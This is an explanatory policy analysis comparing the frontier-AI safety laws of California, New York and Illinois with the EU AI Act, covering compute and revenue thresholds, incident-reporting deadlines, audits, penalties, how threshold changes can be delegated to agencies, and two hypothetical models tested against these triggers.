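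A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Harm to thousands of chatbot users in separate conversations would not meet this definition.

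The main differences appear in the statutory texts: California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the amended RAISE Act, in a New York State Senate bill (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
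| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement to the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York had both removed outside reviews from their bills during negotiations, but the Illinois House passed its version by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed a framework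 that the developer itself writes, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

A bill in the New York State Senate would require the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. None of the three laws currently lets an official block a release because a model is too dangerous.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, far below the EU's maximum of 3%. New York originally set its maximum at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, but lowered it when aligning its law with California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

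All three laws cover models before release. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Every three months, a large frontier developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so the public may not know that the model exists.

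### Changing a threshold without a new statute

The EU lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure and add other benchmarks and indicators as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new Act. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in the same way, but only within the fields that the list already names.

California keeps these decisions with its legislature. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could check. Any change would require the legislature to pass an amendment. SB 53 took just under nine months from its introduction to the governor's signature.

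New York has a new office that can write rules to implement its law and add reporting duties. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so the office probably can't change it by rule. The office will recommend changes each year from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do so from 2029.

The final version of SB 1047 would have let an agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, with the old one staying in force if the agency failed to act. But the agency could not have changed the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. If training costs fell far enough, the law would not have covered powerful models, whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

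Delegating rulemaking to an agency does not guarantee speed. A federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule, collect and answer comments, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. Bullock and colleagues put the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. White House review often adds several months for important rules. Congress can shorten these steps or set a deadline, and agencies can skip some of them for good cause, as the Commerce Department did with a chip rule in October 2023.

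The agency also needs clear authority to define the statute's terms. In 2010 the US Energy Department decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because the statute was ambiguous and judges then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Judges no longer have to do so. If Congress wrote "frontier model" into a law without saying who could define it, an AI developer could bring a similar lawsuit with a better chance of winning.

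A narrow delegation might not be enough either. If Congress let an agency change only the threshold for training operations, the agency could not switch to inference compute or tested capability when training compute stopped being a good measure. A very broad delegation carries a legal risk, because Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has used this requirement to strike down laws only twice, both in 1935, but Bullock and colleagues think the requirement might become stricter. The safest federal statute would therefore name the agency, state which dangers the definition should capture, and explicitly let the agency change both the measure and the threshold. State agencies have their own limits under state law.

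Some definitions could stay current without amendment. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, American regulators keep a list of known chemicals and apply special rules to any chemical that is not on it. A similar AI law could apply strict rules to each new kind of model until regulators understood its abilities and risks. It would follow the frontier without a compute threshold, but someone would have to decide when the strict rules should stop applying to a model, and companies would press for an early decision.

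### Two models and the laws that catch them

Suppose a Californian company trains a very capable model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company earned $2 billion last year and spends $5 billion a year on AI research. It uses the model only internally, mostly to design the next one.

Another company trains a weaker model with 5 × 10^24 operations. The company earned $400 million last year and spends $200 million a year on research. A billion people use its chatbot, 100 million of them in the EU, and 20,000 European businesses have accounts. Some of those businesses use the chatbot to rank job applicants.

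| Trigger | Capable internal model | Weaker model with a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 10^25 operations | Above the threshold, but the Act may not cover an unreleased model | Below the threshold, so only the basic duties apply |
| AI Act, designation by the Commission | The same doubt applies | Possible, because of its many users |
| SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Covered | Not covered |
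| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, $1 billion research spending | Covered | Not covered |
| Digital Services Act, 45 million EU users | Not covered | Covered only if the service counts as an online platform or search engine |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Not covered, unless the company uses it for something like hiring | Covered when employers rank applicants, from December 2027 |
| SB 53, serious incidents | Covered if the incident fits the definition | Not covered |

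SB 53 regulates the internal model the most, but it gives the state only the company's own account of the risks. New York's law would apply only if the company developed or ran the model at least partly in New York.

Even that protection would disappear if a better algorithm let the company train an equally capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations, because none of the three state laws would then cover the model. The company would still exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold.

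The Commission could designate the popular model only if it found that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of much stronger models, so this power might not protect users. The high-risk rules would protect job applicants, but not a lonely teenager who talked to the chatbot every night. The companion chatbot laws in New York and California could protect that teenager, because they cover products based on what the products do rather than how much compute went into their models.

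A statute could cover both approaches by joining triggers with "or" and attaching different duties to each. A company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, or trained a model above a compute threshold, would have to let outsiders test its internal models. From launch, a company whose chatbot offered companionship would have to protect children and people in crisis, and one with more than a few million users would also have to release updates in stages. SB 53 instead joins compute and revenue with "and" for its heaviest duties, so a developer that falls below either figure is exempt from them.
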